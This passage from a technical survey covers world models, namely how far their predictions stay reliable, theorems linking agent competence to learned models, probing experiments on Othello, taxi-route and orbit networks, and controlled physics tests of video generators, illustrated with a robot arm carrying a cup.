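where $d$ is the typical one-step error. The horizon is the largest $H$ for which this stays within the tolerance.

With $d = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 0.2, the horizon is 20 steps if $\lambda = 0$ and 8 steps if $\lambda = 0.2$. If $\lambda = -0.2$, the error never exceeds 0.06, so the horizon is unlimited. If a better model reduces $d$ to 0.001, the horizon grows from 20 steps to 200 with $\lambda = 0$, but only from 8 to 19 with $\lambda = 0.2$. In chaotic systems, better one-step predictions therefore extend the horizon relatively little. Taking a new observation before the horizon runs out may require less effort than improving the model.

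Both $d$ and $\lambda$ are estimates, so the formula alone guarantees nothing. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) derives a guaranteed horizon from a model's own derivatives, but this horizon is tight only for a narrow class of uniformly chaotic systems. For most others, it is very conservative or unavailable.

A stronger result is possible when the environment has an exact symmetry. Suppose turning the scene and the arm's movement by 90 degrees turns the real outcome by 90 degrees, and the model's architecture ensures its predictions turn the same way. Wang proves that the prediction error is then identical in every direction, so an error limit measured on northward carries also holds for eastward ones, even if the recordings contain no eastward carries. The error may still be large. The physics must also have the symmetry. A tabletop has it for turns about the vertical axis, but not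 for tipping the table sideways, which changes the direction of gravity relative to the cup.

Wang combined this symmetry with conformal calibration, and the estimated horizon was never too long in 50 audits. This puts the failure rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence, though only for horizons of up to eight steps. The symmetry made no difference in a two-dimensional task whose layout was already symmetrical. In a three-dimensional task, models with the symmetry needed calibration in only one range of directions. An ordinary model calibrated in one range gave horizons that were too long in 40% of the checks in other directions. This fell to 21% with two ranges and 11% with four. A second ordinary model never gave horizons that were too long, but they were shorter than necessary, and a third was too unstable to audit. The first ordinary model's failures are to be expected when calibration and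 test cases are not exchangeable.

Wang also estimated horizons for public models without this symmetry and compared them with measured ones. Three of these models, from a family of control systems called TD-MPC2, had learned to make a simulated figure walk. Their measured horizons were 0.94, 0.95 and 1.02 times the estimates. Wang then took seven TD-MPC2 checkpoints trained on many tasks and tested each on five. The ratio of measured to estimated horizon fell outside the range from 0.94 to 1.02 in all 35 combinations, and larger models did no better.

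That result is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. The estimated walking horizon was about six steps, so a change of one step moves the ratio by about 0.16, twice the width of the band. When Wang measured the three original models on new episodes, their ratios ranged from 0.16 to 1.10. The method also gives no horizon for some of the 35 combinations, because their dynamics shrink differences.

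An audit of 84 single-task models is more informative. The method gave a horizon for 42 of them, and only 11 of those had a ratio within a much wider band, from 2/3 to 3/2. The measured horizon was typically half the estimate or less, mainly because many models' errors were already close to the tolerance after one step, so the growth rate of small errors hardly mattered. Among the 15 models with measured horizons of at least five steps, the median ratio was 0.94, although Wang chose this grouping after seeing the results.

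The same problem appeared in V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of Meta's model that takes robot actions as input. Its growth rate suggested a horizon of about nine steps at a tolerance of 0.2, but on 40 recorded robot episodes its median error was 0.63 after a single step. The tolerance was poorly suited to this model, since the representations of two successive observations differed by 0.68, and the estimate did not reflect this.

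### What a successful agent must have learned

Other theorems show what an agent must have learned if it performs well. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent has low regret after each of a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the return the agent earns. If the agent always acts optimally, the model is exact.

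A causal model includes what would happen if someone changed one variable from outside, for example by making the arm hurry with a full cup. To do well after many such changes, the arm has to separate the effect of speed from the effect of how full the cup is. Richens and Everitt also showed on synthetic data that they could reconstruct causal relations from how an agent's policy responded to changes.

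Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents given a variety of goals rather than agents facing changes in the environment. They assume that the agent observes the full state and that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Under these assumptions, if the agent keeps its regret low over a sufficiently diverse set of simple multi-step goals, its policy contains all the information needed to simulate the environment approximately.

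The proof extracts this information from the agent's choices. In a simplified version for the cup, the agent makes 100 fast turns and chooses between two goals, spilling at most $k$ times or spilling more than $k$ times. It signals its choice with its first movement. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches goals when $k$ is about 3, the chance of a spill on each turn is about 3%. Repeating this for other actions and outcomes builds a model, even if the agent has no separate component for making predictions.

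*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state. The paper also shows that combinations of just two subgoals are enough for the proof, so the agent can be less general than the original theorem required.

None of these theorems proves that a particular world model is accurate. They assume that the agent has low regret over a very large set of goals or changes, which a test of a few hundred carries cannot establish. Their conclusions are about information in the agent's policy, so they give no reason to think that a separately trained video model used to check that policy is accurate. A model extracted from the policy is also approximate, and a small error in a spill probability can have a large effect over 100 steps. An engineer would still have to measure the extracted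 model's error in the situations the arm will encounter.

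## Tests of what sequence models have learned about their world

The theorems of Richens and colleagues guarantee that an agent's policy contains a model of its environment, but only for agents that succeed at a very wide range of goals. Researchers need experiments to find out what a network trained on one task has learned. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a variable, such as the water level in a cup, from the network's internal activity. The function $g$ in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model is a probe. In an intervention, researchers change the internal activity and check whether the output changes to match. Behavioural tests use only inputs and outputs to check whether the network's predictions are consistent with each other.

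Much of this research uses sequence models, which predict the next item in a list. In a board game or a street map, the experimenter knows the true state exactly, so they can compare it with what the network has learned.

### The Othello experiments

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained only to continue sequences memorises correlations or represents the process that produces the sequences. They used Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of the disc on a square can therefore depend on moves made all over the board.

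The network was a small version of GPT with eight layers. Its training data were lists of moves such as "C5, D6", with no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours. After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for a second network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02%.

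Li and colleagues then trained probes to determine whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the network's activity, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7%, but on about 26% when applied to an untrained network. Even a random network preserves some information about the moves, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board from that by itself. The higher error rate on the untrained network suggests that the probe's accuracy depended mostly on what the trained network had learned.

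A probe can succeed even when the network does not use the variable. For example, a robot's latent state might reveal whether the kitchen lamp is on, even if none of the model's predictions depend on the lamp. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the Othello network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one chosen square, then ran the rest of the network's calculation. They compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the network's top $N$ predictions. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the adjustment and 2.59 without it. The link between the represented board and the predicted moves therefore extended to positions outside the training distribution.

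In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board state if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% per square. The player about to move alternates between black and white, so converting this representation to colour means reversing the labels every other turn, which a weighted sum cannot do. The earlier linear probes had failed because the experimenters had labelled the discs by colour, although the information was present in linear form.

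The new probes also made interventions simpler. Adding one vector to the activity at each layer changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. Adding a different vector erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

The network may not always work out the whole board before choosing a move. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Intervening on the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the researchers suggest that it has several ways of reaching the same answer. An intervention can therefore show that a variable affects the output, but not that the output depends only on that variable. Per-square accuracy can also overstate how well a probe recovers the whole board. If a probe is right on 99.6% of squares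 and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time.

The finding holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that an unsupervised method recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and that all seven models learned similar board features.

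### Whether histories that reach the same state are treated alike

Producing legal next moves is weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes stricter tests for worlds that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton is a finite list of states with a table that, for every state and move, either gives the next state or marks the move as illegal.

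A street has four crossings, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A traveller starts at A and moves one crossing east (E) or west (W) at each step. Only E is legal at A, only W at D, and both at B and C. Because the same moves are legal at B and C, testing only the next move cannot show whether a model distinguishes them. Testing two moves can, because EE is legal from B but would run off the end of the street from C. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two different states in an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other.

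The sequence of moves that distinguishes two states may be long. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that always picks a column at random has learned nothing about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of states.

Their first metric, sequence compression, tests whether a model allows the same continuations after histories that reach the same state. Suppose that all trips in the training data run straight east from A, and that the model has learned to count moves instead of tracking position. It is right about every recorded trip. Now roadworks force a traveller to turn back at C. The histories E and EEW both end at B, where going east is legal. This pair fails the test because the model allows another E after E but rules it out after EEW, when its count of three moves corresponds to D,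 where going east is illegal.

The other metric, sequence distinction, tests whether histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$ get different continuations. Let $L(q)$ be the set of sequences that are legal from state $q$, and $\hat L(s)$ the set that the model accepts after history $s$. Let $\Delta$ contain the sequences that are legal from $q_1$ but become illegal from $q_2$ at the very last move, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the corresponding set for the model. Then

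$$\text{recall} = \frac{\big|\Delta \cap (\hat L(s_1) \setminus \hat L(s_2))\big|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\big|\hat\Delta \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))\big|}{|\hat\Delta|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. For B and C, with sequences of at most two moves, $\Delta$ contains only EE. A model that allows both directions everywhere accepts EE after both histories, so its recall is 0.

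Vafa and colleagues applied these metrics to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. From these they generated turn-by-turn directions of three kinds: shortest routes, shortest routes with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each sequence began with the origin and destination. The transformers had up to 1.5 billion parameters and were tested on origin-destination pairs that did not appear in training.

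Of the routes produced by the model trained on shortest routes, 97% were the shortest possible. In the detour tests, a program replaced each turn the model proposed with a random legal one, with the probability shown in the table. The destination always remained reachable. All values are percentages.

| Test | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top predicted turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
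| Linear probe finds the intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression precision | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 50% detours | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0 | 0 | 74 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, only 69% of routes stayed valid. The training sequences of shortest routes average about 41 tokens, so if the test routes were of similar length, about two-thirds of them contained no detour. That is close to the share that stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

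Even without detours, between 20% and 35% of the models' routes were invalid when Vafa and colleagues chose origins and destinations at random instead of following the training distribution. They used these routes to reconstruct each model's implied map, which had streets that pointed in impossible directions or would need flyovers. To test whether scattered mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map reconstructed from these altered routes was much closer to the real one.

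The metrics are strict and may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each step a probability above 1%, and a pair of histories fails the compression test if any of 30 sampled continuations is accepted after one history but not the other. A model of shortest routes can be right to assign a legal U-turn a probability below 1%, so its distinction recall could be low even if it had a perfect map. The detour results don't have this problem, because they depend on the model's most probable turn.

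Vafa and colleagues found the same influence of training data when they tested both of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games had a compression precision of 98% and completed at least 96% of games legally at every rate of forced moves. The one trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0% and completed only 5% of games legally when 10% of its moves were replaced at random. Experts avoid bad moves and taxi drivers avoid long detours, so recordings of competent behaviour omit many of the states that follow a mistake. Recordings in which the robot arm always carries the cup carefully would also omit many of these states.

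### The planetary orbit study

Kepler's ellipses predicted where planets would be, but Newton's laws also explained the forces on them and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had also learned Newton's laws.

Their method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises when it learns a new task from little data. On the street with four crossings, an experimenter could give each crossing a random label, such as 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D. The experimenter would then fine-tune the network on a few labelled histories and ask for the labels of others. If the network generalises by position, it should give E and EEW the same label, since both end at B. With many random labellings $D$, the scores before rescaling are

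$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

where $\hat m_D(x)$ is the fine-tuned network's label for history $x$, and $\phi(x)$ is the true state. R-IB is high if histories with the same state get the same label, and D-IB is high if histories with different states often get different labels. A network that gives every history the same label has a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB. For orbits, the state is continuous, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network's generalisations with those of an "oracle" that receives the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

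A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in positions on new orbits. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved. But on small tasks based on the Newtonian state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

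They next fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, using the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. The predicted forces were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to find a law that matched the network's predictions. The true law is on the left, and one of the results is on the right:

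$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\, m_1)\big)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems and never found the true law. With predictions from the oracle, it found the true law every time. No single law fitted the network's predictions across samples, and this is better evidence than the formulas themselves. A search for a short formula has to return something even when none fits well, so the formulas should not be read as descriptions of what the network calculates.

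Vafa and colleagues adjusted both tests so that the oracle would not have an unfair advantage. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a network that receives only positions cannot work out the mass, which it needs to predict the force. In the solar system test, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. In the larger test, they included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. The network still did badly in both tests.

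The language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, but the numbers were not identified as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining times were poor. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old.

Vafa and colleagues found signs that Othello networks learn enough of the board to do their original task, instead of its full state. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, even its wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. In the inductive bias tests, networks of all five architectures were also more likely to confuse two boards if the boards had the same legal moves.

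### Structure that a test can miss

A network may contain the right structure without using it when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues' own Othello results give this objection some support. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures training on the game did not help. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both to identify which player had more discs on the board, the Othello-trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the other only 75.4%. Training on the game had produced something useful for reading the board that the scores did not capture. The scores also depend on the number of examples. When it rose from 10 to 500, the Othello-trained transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

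Vafa and colleagues answer that an ordinary probe has the opposite weakness, because many variables may be readable from the same activity and the probe cannot determine which of them the network uses. Their method also avoids the confusion over black and white discs, because it depends only on whether two histories have the same state. Across the networks they tested, better inductive bias scores correlated with better results on new tasks about the board (0.46 to 0.97). They acknowledge that an experimenter has to propose a world model before testing for it. A low score therefore rules out the proposed model as the basis for the network's generalisations, but does not identify the actual basis.

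Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law and attribute the failure to the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 is next to token 3,001. A linear probe on the trained network's token embeddings recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. A network needs accurate positions to calculate the distances on which gravity depends.

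In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of this learned map follows

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The diagnosis is not complete, since the probe looked only at the embeddings, and the network's later layers probably extract finer positions, given how accurate its predictions were.

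Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that small errors would not accumulate. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. To get forces, they also had to restrict how far back it could look. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law requires only the last two positions:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\,\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

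A network that receives a long stretch of an orbit can continue the ellipse without calculating any force. Liu and colleagues report that when the network received only a short stretch, too little to fit the curve, its internal activity represented Newtonian forces.

This makes it less likely that transformers are unable to learn such laws. However, the new orbits had one planet each and all used the same $GM$, whereas the star's mass varied in the original study. Two positions are not enough to determine an unknown mass, so the shortest window would not work there. The result also depended on researchers already knowing which law they wanted. The ellipse and the force law both predict orbits well, so the researchers could not have determined which one the network had learned from accurate predictions on the recorded data alone.

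### Reading a predicate from a latent state

The experiments above used lists of moves, turns and coordinates, so they are only indirect evidence about Dreamer or V-JEPA, which start from images. Models also differ in where they keep their state. A Dreamer-type rollout uses only the latent state, while the video transformers in the survey by Wang and colleagues can also use earlier frames. If a probe fails to find information in a transformer's latest activations, that information may still be available from those frames.

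Latent safety filters already contain a probe, the classifier that Nakamura and colleagues train to separate safe from unsafe latent states. For the cup, an engineer would also want to probe for the fill level, tilt and speed, because together they determine whether a spill can still be avoided.

The engineer can apply the Othello methods directly. As a control, they would train the same probe on an untrained encoder, to check that the world model, rather than the probe, has extracted the fill level. As an intervention, they would shift the latent state in the direction the probe associates with a fuller cup. If the model then predicts spills at lower speeds, its dynamics use the fill level. If the predictions don't change, the rule check could read the fill level correctly and still receive a wrong forecast. To test consistency, they would compare predictions for a cup that reached the same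 position, speed and fill level by two routes.

These readings also have to stay accurate when conditions change. In the taxi study, a linear probe located the intersection 91% of the time, but only 8% of routes were valid when one turn in ten was a detour. Because high probe accuracy on ordinary data is not enough, the engineer should hold out whole conditions, such as a new lamp, a thicker liquid or fast movements with a full cup, and measure the probe's accuracy separately on each. The probe also has to work on predicted latent states, which may differ from the encoded observations it was trained on.

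Average accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If water has spilt in 1% of the recorded states, a classifier that always outputs "not spilt" is 99% accurate. Under an "always" rule, one false alarm at any step is enough to reject a safe carry, so longer carries are more likely to be wrongly rejected.

The rarity of spills also affects which test matters most. An ordinary probe measures whether the latent state contains the information needed to detect a spill, and if it does, the engineer can train a good classifier from thousands of labelled spills. With only a dozen, the result depends much more on which situations the network treats as similar, so the inductive bias probe is more relevant. If the world model groups a full cup with a half-full one because their next few frames look the same, a classifier trained on a handful of labelled spills may not distinguish them.

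Training the model to predict the relevant variable may help. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, some to predict only moves and others to predict both moves and the state of the cube. The state could be read more accurately from the models trained to predict it, and interventions steered those models more reliably. They also gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. An engineer could add a weight sensor to the cup during data collection and train the world model to predict its reading, so that the model's information about the fill level no longer depends on what the encoder keeps from the images.

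## Controlled tests of physical prediction

A world model can keep the right variables in its latent state and still predict the wrong motion. Recordings of the cup often lack the cases that matter most, such as a faster turn or a fuller cup. In a simulator with known laws, researchers can deliberately leave such cases out of the training data and measure the prediction error on them. Kang, Yue and colleagues did this for video generators in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024).

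### Balls in a two-dimensional world

Kang and colleagues used Box2D, a physics program, to make short videos of coloured balls on a plain background. Each shows one ball moving horizontally at a constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball with some horizontal speed falling under gravity. The videos have 32 frames, last 3.2 seconds and show a square world 10 units wide. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. A model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest.

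For each type of motion, models with 22.5, 89.5 or 310 million parameters were trained from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. The balls had a radius between 0.7 and 1.5 and a speed between 1 and 4. In-distribution tests used new values from the same ranges. Out-of-distribution tests changed the balls' size (smaller or larger than in training), their speed (below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6), or both.

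A program then found the balls in the generated frames by their colour, calculated their velocities and averaged the errors:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T}\big|v_t^i - \hat v_t^i\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $v_t^i$ is the measured velocity of ball $i$ in frame $t$, and $\hat v_t^i$ is its true velocity in the simulator. The measurement is slightly imprecise, so even the simulator's own videos of constant motion have an error of 0.010.

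On the in-distribution tests of constant motion, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with the most data. Out of distribution, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. That error is small for a ball moving at a speed of 5, but larger than the speed of a ball moving at 0.4.

More data did not reliably help outside the training range. The middle-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. The results were similar for collisions and falling balls, where errors outside the training range were about ten times those within it, or more.

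The models work on compressed video, so the compression might have caused the errors. To check this, Kang and colleagues compressed and restored the simulator's videos without generating anything new. The error for constant motion rose only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. They also gave a collision model the starting state as numbers or as text. Neither reduced the out-of-distribution error, and text made it much worse.

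### New combinations of familiar objects

A full cup moving fast may be new to a model that has seen full cups and fast-moving cups only separately. Kang and colleagues tested new combinations in PHYRE, a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and hit each other. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight types of object, which makes 70 possible sets. They kept ten sets for testing and trained models on up to 60 others, with 100,000 videos per set. Software could not reliably locate so many similar objects, so ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics.

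| Parameters | Sets in training | Training videos | Judged abnormal, familiar sets | Judged abnormal, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The six sets in the first row already included every pair of object types, yet two-thirds of the videos of new sets looked wrong. Data on how each pair interacts was therefore not enough to predict scenes with several objects. In many of the remaining errors with 60 sets, objects vanished or changed shape. A forecast in which the cup vanishes for a few frames could easily cause a program that looks for spilt water to give the wrong result.

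Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the number of videos. The table is weak evidence for this because variety and the number of videos both grew tenfold together. Their experiments with missing speeds, described below, are better evidence because the number of videos stayed the same.

The 10% rate also includes only videos that looked wrong to people asked for their first impression. Some of the videos that looked right ended differently from the simulation. For example, when a difference of about one pixel determines whether a ball fits through a gap, the model can generate a believable video with the wrong outcome. The same problem could occur when the water level is just below a rim.

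### A ball at a speed missing from the training data

In one experiment on constant motion, all the training balls moved at speeds between 1 and 1.25 or between 3.75 and 4. A test ball moving at a speed of 2 would advance 0.2 units in each 0.1-second frame, which is clear from the three given frames. By the law of inertia, it should travel another 5.8 units in the remaining 29 frames.

Kang and colleagues found that balls at speeds missing from the training data tended to speed up or slow down until they resembled the training examples. A model that had learned to keep the speed constant would not make this error. If the ball slowed to 1.25, it would travel only about 3.6 units and finish 2.2 units short of its correct position, more than a fifth of the width of the world.

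With a smaller gap in the training speeds, the model correctly continued the motion of most balls. Putting back some of the missing speeds also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed at 200,000. The model could therefore fill small gaps between training examples, and its accuracy depended on how close the nearest examples were.

This behaviour is called case-based generalization, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Another experiment gives more direct evidence for it. A model trained on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4 was tested on slower balls. The balls it generated moved too fast, but still to the right. A second model was also trained on mirror images of the videos, in which the balls move left. When this model was given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes reversed the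 ball's direction. A slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a ball moving left than a fast ball moving right is, so the mirrored videos may have become the nearest match.

Collisions between two balls show what counts as a gap in the training data when there are two variables. Kang and colleagues removed square regions from the grid of the balls' starting speeds. Errors stayed small if training examples surrounded the missing region, but were large if the region was outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the area a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all the training points.

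In the cup example, suppose the recordings cover empty cups at all speeds but full cups only at low speeds. On a chart of fill level against speed, the edge of the hull would run diagonally and leave out the corner with full cups at high speeds. A fast turn with a full cup is therefore outside the hull, where this experiment suggests that errors are largest.

### Colour before speed

Kang and colleagues tested attributes against each other in pairs to find out what makes a training example "close" to a new case. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square immediately after the given frames, and a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so the model matched examples by colour and changed the shape to fit.

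In similar tests, the order of priority was colour, size, speed, then shape. Replacing the video compressor with one from another system, CogVideo, did not change this order. In a control experiment with only red balls, the model predicted the same sizes and speeds accurately, so the errors came from the conflict between attributes.

The order is not strict. When sizes and speeds varied continuously, the model usually preserved new combinations of the two, with only a slight preference for size. Kang and colleagues suspect that the order reflects how many pixels each attribute affects. Changing a ball into a square alters only the pixels near its edge, while changing its colour alters nearly all of its pixels. When they used a red ring and a blue ball, for which changing the shape also alters many pixels, the model sometimes changed the colour instead of the shape.

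Colour affects the model's predictions more than speed does, which is worrying for a safety check. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, the model made slow blue balls move much faster than they should. In a version of the test that used CogVideo's compressor, fast red balls slowed down. If the robot's recordings showed a red cup only being carried slowly, a similar model might predict that the cup slows down on a fast turn, and so fail to predict the spill.

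The model can also generate scenes that match no single training video. In one experiment, half of the training videos showed a moving square beside a stationary ball, and the other half showed a ball bouncing off a wall beside a stationary square. The model correctly generated a scene in which both moved. In another case, the training data included a red ball in collisions but never in bounces off the wall, and the red ball sometimes disappeared after a collision near the wall. Kang and colleagues attribute these results to the model retrieving and combining pieces of the training videos, which works only if suitable pieces exist.

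### From simulated balls to natural video

Kang and colleagues controlled all the training data, so they could be sure it did not include the test speeds. The simulator also gave them the exact velocities. Nobody outside the developer can rule out that a large commercial video model was trained on something very similar to the test. The experiments show that a model can predict accurately within the training range and still make large errors just outside it, and that more examples from the same range may not help. The orbit study in the previous section found a similar difference between predicting motion and learning the law behind it.

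These tests do not show what a much larger model would learn from natural video. The largest model had 456 million parameters, and each model of constant motion was trained on a single type of event. Millions of hours of video include balls, cars and thrown objects moving at many speeds, so a speed missing for one object may be common for another. That variety could lead a model to learn a general rule, or it could just leave fewer gaps between examples, and it would be hard to tell which had happened from the model's predictions.

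In one test, Kang and colleagues tried to address this difference by taking Stable Video Diffusion, a model pretrained on natural video, and training it further on constant motion. Its error was 0.051 in distribution and 0.908 out of distribution, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for a model trained from scratch. Pretraining did not solve the problem here, but the pretrained model was also worse in distribution, perhaps because coloured discs look so unlike its original data. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well such models predict the motion of real objects.

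*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same experiments, citing them as a sign that video models could acquire physical laws with enough data. The results on new combinations give this view some support, but those on new speeds do not. Adding data helped when it filled in missing combinations, and the data on speeds never went beyond the original range.

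The orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggest that design matters too. What the network learned depended on how it received positions and how much of the past it could use. Kang and colleagues found that scaling alone is not enough, but they tested only one family of video generators. A different design might need less variety in the data.

### Predicting filmed experiments

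Motamed and colleagues argue that synthetic scenes are a poor test for models trained on real video, because the models may fail simply because the scenes look unfamiliar. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, uses films of 66 real experiments covering solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three fixed camera positions, producing 396 eight-second videos.

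A model receives either the first three seconds of a real film or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a description of the scene that does not reveal the outcome. It generates the next five seconds, and a program compares the result with the real film using four measures. One compares where motion occurs, another where and when it occurs, and a third where and how much of it occurs. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels.

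The measures of motion use intersection over union, which is the area where both videos show motion divided by the area where at least one does. If the real film and the generated video each have motion in 100 pixels and 40 of those pixels overlap, the value is 40/160, or 0.25. Even two real takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly. Motamed and colleagues therefore scale the combined score so that a second real take gets 100, which is a more relevant ceiling than perfect agreement. Nobody asked people to predict the films, so the score doesn't compare models with humans.

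The best of the eight original models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that receives several frames, scored 29.5. The version that receives one frame scored 20.3. The original Sora from OpenAI scored 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. Given pairs of real and generated videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, correctly picked out the generated one 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 77.3% of the time for the better VideoPoet version.

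Motamed and colleagues conclude that visual realism and physical understanding are not significantly correlated. But they tested eight models, so only a very strong correlation would have been significant, and Sora had a large influence on the result. Sora scored low partly because it added cuts, which the measures penalise. Adding cuts violates the instruction to keep the camera still, but may have little to do with physics. Individual cases support the conclusion more convincingly. For a scene in which a burning match goes into water, Runway's Gen 3 produced a photorealistic video in which a candle appeared and lit up.

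People also compared videos from 25 of the experiments. For six of the eight models, including the one with the highest score, they judged the real film more plausible than the generated one in all 25 cases. When they compared two models, they preferred the one with the higher Physics-IQ score in three of four pairings, and the models in the fourth had almost equal scores.

### How much of the score is physics

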